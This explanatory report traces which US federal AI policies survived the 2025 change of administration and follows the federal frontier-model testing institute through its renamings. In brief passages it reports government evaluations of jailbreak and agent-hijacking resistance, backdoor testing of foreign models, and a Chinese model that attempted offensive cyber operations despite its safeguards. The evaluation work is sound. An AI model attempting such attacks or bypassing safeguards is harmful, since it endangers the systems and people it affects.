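# Which US AI policies survived the 2025 change of administration, and what their survival shows

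## The two administrations and their AI documents

United States federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) rests on a few statutes and on presidential and staff instructions to government agencies, which change more easily. President Joe Biden's two main instructions on AI were Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), signed on 30 October 2023, and National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued on 24 October 2024. Donald Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and replaced NSM-25 in June 2026. Many of the measures that agencies had started under the two documents continued, sometimes with a new name or new wording. Others stopped, and some of those later returned.

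### Four kinds of instrument

How easily a new president can undo a predecessor's policy depends on its form. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for Congress, made this point when Trump first took over from Barack Obama, according to *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, a note published at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A president cannot repeal a statute alone but can change almost everything else, some of it much faster than the rest.

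An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, written for CRS, that the power is nonetheless widely accepted, and that an order has the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. An order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone with the authority changes it. A new president can normally change it at once with another order, without consulting the other branches. In an example Richards gives, George H. W. Bush issued an order in April 1992 requiring federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked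 it in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009.

Congress can also cancel an order that rests on delegated power, though it usually needs enough votes to override a veto. It can instead protect an order by writing its terms into statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia but not with EO 14110.

A national security memorandum does the same job for defence, intelligence and related foreign policy. The name varies with the president, and Trump's are called "national security presidential memoranda". The Justice Department's 2000 opinion *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* concluded that the form of the document makes no difference to its legal effect. Both directives and executive orders survive a change of administration until a president changes or revokes them. A more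 practical difference is that part of a national security memorandum can be classified, as part of NSM-25 is.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agencies' spending and administration for the president. Its memoranda tell agencies in detail how to carry out a law or an order. OMB can replace its own memoranda, and a president can tell it to. Harris and Jaikaran (2024) write in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, another CRS report, that OMB's 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-24-10, served two acts of Congress as well as EO 14110. Trump could have that memorandum rewritten, but revoking EO 14110 did not change the two acts.

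Agency rules are the hardest of the four to undo. An agency writes them under a power that Congress has given it, and they can bind companies and private citizens. According to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), the agency usually publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and takes comments from the public. It then answers the significant comments, publishes a final rule and generally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Repealing a rule generally requires the same process (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021; *Regulatory Process Summary*, Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025). If someone sues, the agency must give good reasons for the change and must have considered the people who relied on the old rule.

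None of this protects a rule that an outgoing administration has not finished. A proposed rule imposes no duties, and a new administration can stop work on it. An agency can generally withdraw even a final rule without asking for comments if the Federal Register has not published it. Recent presidents have typically ordered such halts in their first days in office.

### Biden's order and memorandum

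The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with the statement that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", then sets out eight principles. AI must be safe and secure, which Biden tied to testing systems before use. The government should promote innovation and competition, partly by attracting foreign talent, and should support workers, including through collective bargaining. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights and protect consumers and privacy. The government should also manage the risks of its own use of AI and lead internationally by building safeguards with other countries.

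Most of the order's text assigned tasks to federal agencies. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counts over 100 requirements. Harris and Jaikaran likewise found more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, with 27 requirements in the section on safety and security alone. Many of the tasks were to produce a report, guidelines or a plan. Some set up programmes, such as a pilot to give researchers access to computing power. A few were meant to create legal duties for companies, notably an instruction to the Commerce Department to make developers of the most capable models report on their training and testing.

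The order's deadlines were short, mostly between 90 and 270 days. By the dates Harris and Jaikaran calculated in April 2024, only two of the one-off safety tasks with a deadline fell due after Biden left office: security reviews of certain federal data, due on 22 January 2025, and guidance on labelling the government's own digital content, due that June. Agencies could miss deadlines, but the schedule meant that much of the order should have turned into finished documents before anybody could revoke it.

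One of the safety tasks, in section 4.8, was to write a separate memorandum on national security. It was due in July 2024 and came about three months late, as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. Biden gave it three objectives:

- The United States must lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
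- The government must use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards for rights and safety.
- The government must keep building a stable and responsible framework for governing AI internationally, together with allies and partners.

### Trump's stated aims

Republicans had campaigned against EO 14110. Their party platform called it "dangerous", and Senator Ted Cruz called the Biden administration's AI safety standards "woke", according to the government technology news site FedScoop. On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking EO 14110, Trump signed EO 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

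Trump's order is much shorter than Biden's. Its statement of policy is a single sentence, which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The preamble adds that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump gave three senior advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving the policy.

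They delivered it on 23 July 2025. The AI Action Plan, formally *Winning the Race*, runs to 23 pages and has three parts, or pillars. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, summarised them on publication:

- *Accelerate AI Innovation*, the longest, covers deregulation, open models, research, worker training, and the use of AI in government and the military.
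- *Build American AI Infrastructure* covers permits for data centres, the power grid, chip factories and cybersecurity.
- *Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security* covers exports of American AI to allies, export controls against rivals, government testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for national security risks, and biosecurity.

The plan's proposals are not binding by themselves. Trump put some of them into effect on the day of publication by signing three executive orders, on data centre permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government. CSET noted omissions from the plan, most notably immigration, which many of the companies and groups consulted had asked to see included.

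The two programmes differ most in what they treat as the danger. Biden's order, EO 14110, listed fraud, discrimination, displaced workers and national security risks, and proposed to manage them as AI spread. In the Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump's advisers accused the order of foreshadowing "an onerous regulatory regime" and treated slow adoption as a bottleneck. The Plan drops equity and collective bargaining from the list of goals. Abroad, it replaces the aim of building common safeguards with selling American technology and countering Chinese influence.

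The two administrations differed less on other subjects. Both presidents wanted the United States to lead in AI and researchers to have more computing power, and both assigned federal testing of frontier models to the same part of the Commerce Department. Michael Kratsios, one of the plan's three authors, had also helped write an AI order in Trump's first term, and Biden's own order built on it.

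### What the revocation left in place

Trump revoked EO 14110 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), a long list of Biden directives in which the AI order is item (ggg). He later put the number of directives revoked by that order at 78 in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), which rescinded more of them. Revoking EO 14110 ended its instructions to agencies, but no clause in EO 14148 cancels the reports, guidelines, programmes or proposed rules that agencies had already produced under the revoked orders. Trump told two White House policy directors to review this work.

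EO 14179 made that review specific to AI. Under section 5, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security had to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under EO 14110, and identify any that might conflict with or obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, as far as the law allowed. Where that would take time, they had to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. Section 5 also gave OMB 60 days to revise its two AI memoranda, M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI and M-24-18 on their purchases of it.

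Formally, then, an action stood unless somebody found a reason to object, but in practice officials tended to wait for approval. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an analysis for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, David Robusto wrote that once a president has revoked the order behind their work, career officials generally expect to start nothing new, wind down whatever the review finds disagreeable, and return to normal only when the new administration has reaffirmed a programme. EO 14179 set no deadline for finishing the review of agency actions and did not require anyone to publish the results. No single official ruling covers what survived, so each measure needs its own history.

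The list in EO 14148 does not include NSM-25, although it includes the order that led to the memorandum. Trump told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and to recommend, within 45 days, which to rescind. NSM-25 stayed in force for more than 16 months, until the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it.

Agencies had done much of the work by the time of the revocation. The law firm Mintz (2025) counted over 60 existing studies, reports, guidance documents and agency councils, and called the revocation "to some degree a symbolic first move". Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025): "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." Her claim is right about the reports but too strong for anything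 that still needed an official to run, fund or sign it.

Robusto's analysis is more useful here, because it sorts the order's outputs by kind. Standalone projects were the safest. Once the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published its guide to the risks of generative AI, the guide was out in the world, and the new administration would have had to go to some trouble to withdraw it. The other three kinds were all more exposed:

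- **Guidelines** depend on the office that issued them. The OMB memoranda were in the most obvious danger, since Trump had named them in EO 14179.
- **Programmes** depend on staff and money. The computing pilot for researchers had lost its founding document, and Robusto thought it might carry on with existing projects while taking no new ones.
- **Regulations** depended on how far they had got. The Commerce Department had proposed two rules under EO 14110, one on reporting by developers of frontier models and one on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services. It had finished neither.

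A final rule would have been the best protected product of EO 14110, because the new administration would have needed another round of notice and comment to repeal it. The two rules were unfinished, so they fell under the freeze on pending regulations that Trump ordered on his first day. Axios (2025) reported that, under the same freeze, agencies were to consider delaying by 60 days or more the rules already published in the Federal Register.

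The federal institute that tests frontier models, then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI), fits none of the four kinds. The Commerce Department announced it within days of EO 14110 but created it under the department's older powers, so revoking the order did not affect the institute's legal basis.

GAO found 94 government-wide AI requirements in effect as of July 2025, based on five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. Trump had signed all six orders, two of them in his first term. The 94 cannot be compared directly with the 100-odd requirements of EO 14110, because GAO left out completed tasks and requirements that applied to only one agency.

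### Timeline, October 2023 to October 2026

The two June 2026 dates come from Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The last two entries are deadlines, counted from the signing of NSPM-11.

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs EO 14110.
- **January 2024:** The Commerce Department proposes a rule on foreign customers who train large AI models on US cloud services.
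- **28 March 2024:** OMB issues M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI.
- **September 2024:** The Commerce Department proposes a rule on reporting by developers of frontier models.
- **September 2024:** OMB issues M-24-18, on agencies' purchases of AI.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden signs NSM-25.
- **14 January 2025:** Biden signs EO 14141, on building AI data centres on federal land.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump takes office, revokes EO 14110 through EO 14148 and freezes pending regulations.
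- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs EO 14179, which orders the review of actions under EO 14110.
- **14 March 2025:** Trump signs EO 14236, a second round of rescissions.
- **April 2025:** OMB replaces M-24-10 and M-24-18 with M-25-21 and M-25-22.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, and Trump signs three related executive orders.
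- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs EO 14409, which sets up voluntary government review of some AI models before release.
- **5 June 2026:** Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25.
- **3 September 2026:** Deadline for a new policy on AI in national security systems and for a classified annex to NSPM-11.
- **3 October 2026:** Deadline for agencies' new testing methods and procurement reviews under NSPM-11.

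## What a change of government can and cannot test

Two governments with opposed aims have now handled the same set of AI measures. How well this tested the measures that survived depends on how closely the 2025 handover resembled an experiment and on what their survival is supposed to prove.

### The handover as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that resembles an experiment closely enough for them to learn about causes from it. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Scotland, whose government set a minimum price for a unit of alcohol in 2018. England had no such policy, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries to estimate roughly what would have happened in Scotland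 without the minimum price.

Methodologists disagree about how strictly to define a natural experiment. In *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences* (2012), the political scientist Thad Dunning judges one by how plausible it is that something as good as chance decided who was exposed to the event, how credible the statistical model is, and how relevant the event is to the causal claim. Craig and colleagues accept a wider range of events, partly because "as good as random" is hard to pin down. They still want the event to split a population into groups that differ in exposure but are otherwise alike. Researchers also have to rule out anything else that changed at the same time and could have produced the result.

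The timing of the 2025 handover comes closest to meeting these conditions. The Constitution fixed the date, and AI policy probably had little to do with who won, so no measure came under a hostile president because of its own merits or faults. But what happened to each measure afterwards was far from random. Trump's staff chose to revoke EO 14110 but not NSM-25, and the review that followed was meant to identify measures that conflicted with the new policy. Biden's officials also chose their deadlines and legal powers knowing that an election was coming.

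The 2025 change of administration has no proper comparison group. All of Biden's AI measures came under the same new president on the same day, and nobody can observe a United States in which Kamala Harris won. The nearest substitute is to compare measures under EO 14110 with measures under NSM-25, which kept its legal force for another 16 months, but the two documents dealt with different subjects. If the national security measures survived better, that could be because Trump had not revoked the memorandum or because the parties agree more about national security.

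The test requires that nothing else change at the same time, but much else did. The new administration was also cutting the federal workforce, so a programme could end because its staff had left, without anyone having decided against it. AI also improved a great deal between January 2025 and late 2026. An official might have brought back a testing programme in 2026 because the models had become more dangerous, which would be little evidence of how well the programme had withstood politics.

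Dunning's question about relevance raises a subtler problem. A change of government tests a measure only if the new government opposes that measure, and the two sides already agreed on much of AI policy before the election. In May 2024 the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy* described "substantial and surprising overlap" between Trump's first-term policies and Biden's. Biden had expanded Trump's use of export controls against Chinese technology companies, and both presidents had promoted "trustworthy" AI in government. The analysis predicted that export controls would continue whoever won. It also said that work on authenticating AI-generated content might well be kept, and that Trump might repeal compulsory reporting by AI developers. If outsiders could see agreement on a measure before the election, its survival afterwards was hardly a test.

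The previous handover supports the same conclusion. Of the 42 executive orders Biden signed in his first 100 days, 21 aimed directly at revoking Trump's actions, according to Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024). Yet two AI orders from Trump's first term survived Biden's presidency and were among the six that GAO found in effect in July 2025.

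Finally, all eight groups of measures went through the same handover, so they are far from being eight independent trials. The president revoked the order behind most of them in a single act, and a small group of advisers reviewed what had been done under it.

Crasnow (2015), in *Natural Experiments and Pluralism in Political Science*, argues that a natural experiment that falls short of the ideal can still support some inferences, and that the details of a case can reveal how a cause worked. One such detail is an agency notice in which the new officials explain why they are keeping a programme. Because there is only one handover to study, such details deserve more weight than a count of the policies that survived.

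### Three meanings of "robust"

People who call a policy robust may mean that it is politically durable, meaning it stays in force when the government changes. The 2025 change of administration tested durability directly, but only once.

They may instead mean that the policy gives acceptable results across many different futures. Robust decision making uses this sense. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed the method for choices where people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts run each policy through many simulated futures and look for the conditions under which it does badly. They prefer a policy that does tolerably in most futures, even if another would do better in the one that seems most likely. For AI policy, futures can differ not only in whether the president changes, but also in how fast the technology improves, which companies or countries lead, and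 whether there has been a serious accident.

Or they may mean that the policy is effective, in other words that it brings about the result it was meant to bring about.

A policy can easily have one of these properties without the others. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 executive orders at once, which the White House described as "obsolete or inactive". *Executive Action that Lasts*, by the political scientists Lowande and Poznansky, uses this case to show that an order can remain in force long after it has served its purpose. All of these orders were politically durable until Reagan revoked them, but most no longer did anything, so they were neither effective nor ready for any particular future.

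The reporting duty in EO 14110 shows how a measure might be effective without being robust in either of the other senses. It applied to companies that trained a model using more than a set amount of computation. Such a threshold could work well as long as dangerous abilities require that much computation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute warned that the threshold might be short-lived, since a different approach to AI could make computation the wrong thing to measure. A president could also revoke the reporting duty.

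### How long orders and programmes usually last

Presidents leave most executive orders alone, so survival alone is not surprising. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, collected nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that 74% of the non-ceremonial ones had never been revoked. An order had about an 11% chance of being revoked during the presidential term after the one in which it was signed. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was signed when one party held both the presidency and Congress. The second difference should have favoured EO 14110, because Biden signed it while Republicans controlled the House.

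Their study builds on Thrower (2017), *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, which covered orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, which estimates how an order's risk of revocation over time depends on its own features and on the political climate. She found support for her theory that both matter. Lowande and Poznansky corrected some errors in the data and got broadly similar results from her original model. But they could make most of the political effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other variables they included. The effect of disagreement between the issuing president and the sitting president held up best. Another difficulty is that Reagan's mass revocation alone accounts for about 23% of the revocations in the original data. The direction of the party effect is therefore more believable than any precise estimate of its size.

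A simpler count found almost no party effect. James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee reported in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017) that later presidents had reversed 508, or 12%, of the 4,244 orders issued from Harry Truman to Barack Obama. Presidents who succeeded someone from the other party reversed orders at about the same yearly rate as those who succeeded someone from their own. Pfiffner and Lee suggest that this is because most orders are routine and administrative, which EO 14110 was not.

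Presidents can also amend or supersede an order instead of revoking it. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents eventually altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some overlap. It also reports that, in their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. Trump's 78 revocations on a single day in 2025 are far more than any of these first-year totals, even allowing for the memoranda among them, so historical averages probably understate the risk to Biden's measures.

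Laine's *Left, Right, Left*, a 2026 dissertation covering 8,304 orders and presidential memoranda from 1945 to 2025, finds that since 1995 presidents have increasingly focused their reversals on issues of values and identity rather than practical problem-solving. The best predictors of reversal were a policy's age, its visibility and whether presidents had reversed it before. On this account, the equity provisions of EO 14110 were much more likely to be reversed than its technical standards, regardless of the merits of either.

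These figures describe orders, not the programmes, guides and offices that agencies build under them. The closest research on those is *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010), which followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. It found high rates of cuts, alterations and elimination, as UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports. The rates rose when control of Congress changed parties.

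In a Niskanen Center interview about this work, the political scientist Eric Patashnik put the chance that a programme would change or die at 4 to 5% a year during its first decade. That compounds to roughly 33 to 40% over ten years, but only 8 to 10% over two. At that rate, an ordinary young programme would have had about a 90% chance of lasting from January 2025 to the end of 2026 unchanged. Patashnik adds that people think of government programmes as immortal because they see Social Security and the interstate highways and forget the programmes that disappeared. Anyone who starts from a list of surviving AI policies can easily make the same mistake.

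A policy that has survived one or even two hostile changes of administration may not survive the next. Lowande and Poznansky cited the Clinton order behind the government's environmental justice office as an example of lasting executive action, because it was still in effect even though George W. Bush and Trump had both opposed the office's work. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Other reasons a measure might survive

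There are at least six explanations for survival that do not require a measure to be any good:

- Inertia. Reversing a policy takes staff time and usually consultation with the agencies that run it. Officials with more urgent things to do may leave a measure alone without ever having decided to keep it.
- A basis in statute. If Congress required the measure, or something close to it, the survivor is really the statute.
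- Industry support. Companies that have spent money adapting to a policy, or that profit from it, have a reason to defend it. Lowande and Poznansky use the example of a president who opens federal waters to oil drilling: once companies have invested in the leases, a reversal would cost them dearly.
- Low cost or low visibility. A measure that costs little and never makes the news offers a new president little to gain by attacking it.
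- Shared advisers and drafters. AI policy is a small field, and some people, Michael Kratsios among them, have worked on it in more than one administration. Continuity may reflect agreement among a few dozen specialists more than agreement between the parties.
- Vague wording. Both presidents could sign an order calling for "trustworthy" AI, because each could decide what the word meant. If the text stays the same while agencies change what they do under it, only the wording has survived.

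Some of these explanations for a measure's survival overlap with its quality. Companies may support a testing programme because the tests are useful to them, and Congress may have written a measure into law because members of both parties had already seen it work. Low cost is also a merit, other things being equal. So a measure may still be good when one of these explanations applies, but its survival is weaker evidence that it is.

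### How much survival should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes it possible to say how much weaker. Here "robust" has to mean effective or acceptable across many futures, since in the political sense a measure that survived the handover has been durable by definition. The rule can be written as:

odds after survival = odds before × (survival rate of robust measures ÷ survival rate of other measures)

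These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a measure had a 50% chance of being robust before the handover, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose 80% of robust measures survive and 50% of the others do. Survival then multiplies the odds by 80/50, or 1.6, which raises the probability that the measure is robust to about 62%. If the new administration drops the measure, the multiplier is 20/50, or 0.4, and the probability falls to about 29%.

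In the table, the starting point stays at 50% and the survival rate of robust measures stays at 80%. Only the survival rate of other measures changes.

| Survival rate of other measures | Chance of being robust, if it survived | Chance of being robust, if dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 75% | 52% | 44% |

The bottom row is worrying because survival moves the estimate by only about two points if three-quarters of the non-robust measures survive anyway. Historical base rates suggest that this is plausible. Presidents leave about 89% of orders unrevoked through the next term. If non-robust AI measures survived that often, survival could raise the estimate to at most 53%, even if every robust measure were certain to survive. The top row fits a measure that the new administration had strong reasons to remove and could have removed easily. The survival of one such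 measure is stronger evidence than the survival of many measures that nobody opposed.

The 80% figure is also questionable. An effective measure may be more conspicuous, and so an easier target, because it makes companies do something they would rather not do. If robust measures survive just as often as others, survival is not evidence that a measure is robust, and if they survive less often, survival is evidence that it is not. This is most likely with binding rules on companies.

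Surviving a second change of government would add evidence if that survival were independent of the first. Under the first set of assumptions (80% and 50%), two independent survivals would raise the probability from 50% to about 72%. But if the same statute protected the measure both times, the second survival would add very little.

### Five outcomes, on paper and in practice

"Survived" is too crude a word for what happened to most of the measures. A finer description needs five labels:

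- *Kept*: the measure continues with the same main task and scope, perhaps under a new name.
- *Rewritten*: the new administration replaced the text with its own, but the central mechanism continues.
- *Narrowed*: part of the measure continues and a substantial part has gone, so that it covers fewer risks, agencies or companies than before.
- *Dropped*: officials revoked or withdrew the measure, or let it lapse, and put nothing comparable in its place.
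- *Revived*: the measure had ended or stalled, and officials later brought it back in a recognisable form, which may be weaker than the original.

Some measures need two labels, because their parts fared differently or because their fate changed between 2025 and 2026. The labels also differ in how much they help us choose between the rival explanations. Inertia can explain why officials kept a measure without comment, but not why they revived one, since someone had to act to restart it. Rewriting a measure is stronger evidence against inertia than keeping it, but weaker than reviving it. It shows that the new officials looked at the policy and chose to have one like it, though sometimes a statute left them no choice.

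Each label can describe either the documents or what people do, and the two can differ. A measure survives on paper if its legal text is in force or its office still exists. It survives in practice if it has staff and money and people still do the work it was set up for, such as running tests, publishing results and rejecting non-compliant purchases. Reagan's 360 orders had survived only on paper. Other measures survive only in practice, as when an agency keeps using a guide after a president has revoked the order that called for it.

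Survival on paper is much easier to check than survival in practice, because the Federal Register and agency websites record formal changes to policy. The academic figures on executive orders also measure only survival on paper, since they count formal revocations and miss orders that agencies have quietly stopped following. Evidence of survival in practice has to come from budgets, staff numbers, missed deadlines and published work, and it is patchy for several of the AI measures.

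## The federal institute that tests frontier models

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) has had three names under two presidents. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by late October 2026. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It is best known for testing frontier models, which developers submit voluntarily, for abilities that could threaten national security.

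### From launch to the change of government

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute outlasted Biden's AI order, EO 14110, because the department had relied on its older powers to create it, although *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) attributes the institute to the order itself. But Congress had not written the institute into law, so the new administration was free to close it.

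AISI spent most of its first year recruiting partners. A timeline on the wiki EA Crux Project dates AISI's consortium of more than 200 members to February 2024 and its first model-access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to 29 August 2024. That November, AISI and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Biden gave the institute a much fuller mandate in NSM-25, issued in October 2024. Section 3.3(c) made Commerce, acting through AISI, the government's "primary" point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. AISI had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It also had to write guidance for developers and report its findings to the president at least once a year. Other agencies had to send it their own test results within 30 days. Classified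 testing stayed with the National Security Agency (NSA) for cyberattack risks and the Energy Department for nuclear risks.

Nearly all of this fell due after Biden left office.

### A new name and an edited mandate

The institute's prospects looked poor in early 2025. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration, and the administration left AISI out of an AI summit in Paris. But in late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that gave the agency largely the same responsibilities under a new name, which at that point still included the word "safety".

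Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the idea at an awards ceremony on 27 May. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him saying that companies want somewhere to have a model checked, and that "we're not going to regulate it". He used harsher language when he announced the final name a week later, complaining in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

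The duties listed below that complaint are much closer to those in Biden's memorandum than the complaint's tone suggests. CAISI was to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, as AISI had done. The duties differ mainly in what CAISI would test for.

| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | Commerce statement, June 2025 |
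|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Named | Named, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Models acting autonomously | Named | Not named |
| Nuclear risks | Left to the Energy Department | Not named |
| Privacy, discrimination, bias, free expression and other rights | To be tested "as appropriate" | Absent |
| Harassment and impersonation | Guidance for developers | Absent |
| Foreign models | No specific task | Test abilities, security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
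| Foreign regulation | No specific task | Resist "burdensome" rules on American technology |

The institute clearly lost its rights tests. It is less certain that it lost its autonomy tests, because Lutnick introduced the three named threats with "such as", which leaves room for others. Still, NSM-25 had told AISI to check whether models could carry out malicious behaviour on their own, and Lutnick's word "demonstrable" would discourage anyone from studying a danger that had not yet appeared.

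A month later, in the AI Action Plan, Trump's advisers added testing for ideological bias to the institute's tasks. They asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", as quoted in a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman. So "bias" remained part of the institute's work, but its meaning changed from discrimination against people under Biden to political slant in Chinese models under Trump.

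Lutnick could rearrange his department, but he could not repeal a presidential memorandum, and NSM-25 stayed in force until June 2026. The duty to test for risks to rights therefore formally outlasted his statement by a year, though CAISI was unlikely to carry it out. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented for CAISI that March were adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

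The Action Plan gave CAISI many other tasks. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) singles out CAISI's evaluations of national security risks in frontier models, its role in setting standards, and its support for a wider field of AI evaluation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, later sorted CAISI's tasks under the Plan and Lutnick's statement into four groups: bringing expertise into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring AI progress, and sharing the results.

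The third name matters much less than the second. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page in November 2026 were almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

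### Agreements and evaluations

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of leading American developers cooperating with it to five. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes some of the agreements' terms. The government can evaluate models before release and continue studying them afterwards. Developers often provide versions with safeguards weakened or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. Classified testing goes beyond the role Biden gave AISI, which was to lead the unclassified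 tests.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The figure shows that people were doing the work but does not measure how well they did it. NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release or how many dated from the AISI period, and most of the results are not public.

The assessments CAISI has published under its own name focus on Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how these reports work. CAISI rates models on a common scale, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

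CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its results on safeguards and security were mixed. It seemed more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) and to attacks that hijack AI agents. NIST added that people who run such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

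In July 2026, the institute and its British counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Khanna, the evaluators found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests.

One project has run under all three names. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, announced a research agreement with AISI in February 2025, and the first product appeared on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions, called DualChem, whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at around 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question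 might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

The institute's foreign partnerships have also continued. In November 2024 it founded an international network of similar government bodies. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, still publishes shared advice on testing (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*).

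### The pause in publishing

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop releasing reports on the models it tested, at least while agencies implemented Trump's new order, EO 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing internally. The order has the NSA lead a review of advanced models, and some officials objected that it gave others work CAISI was already doing.

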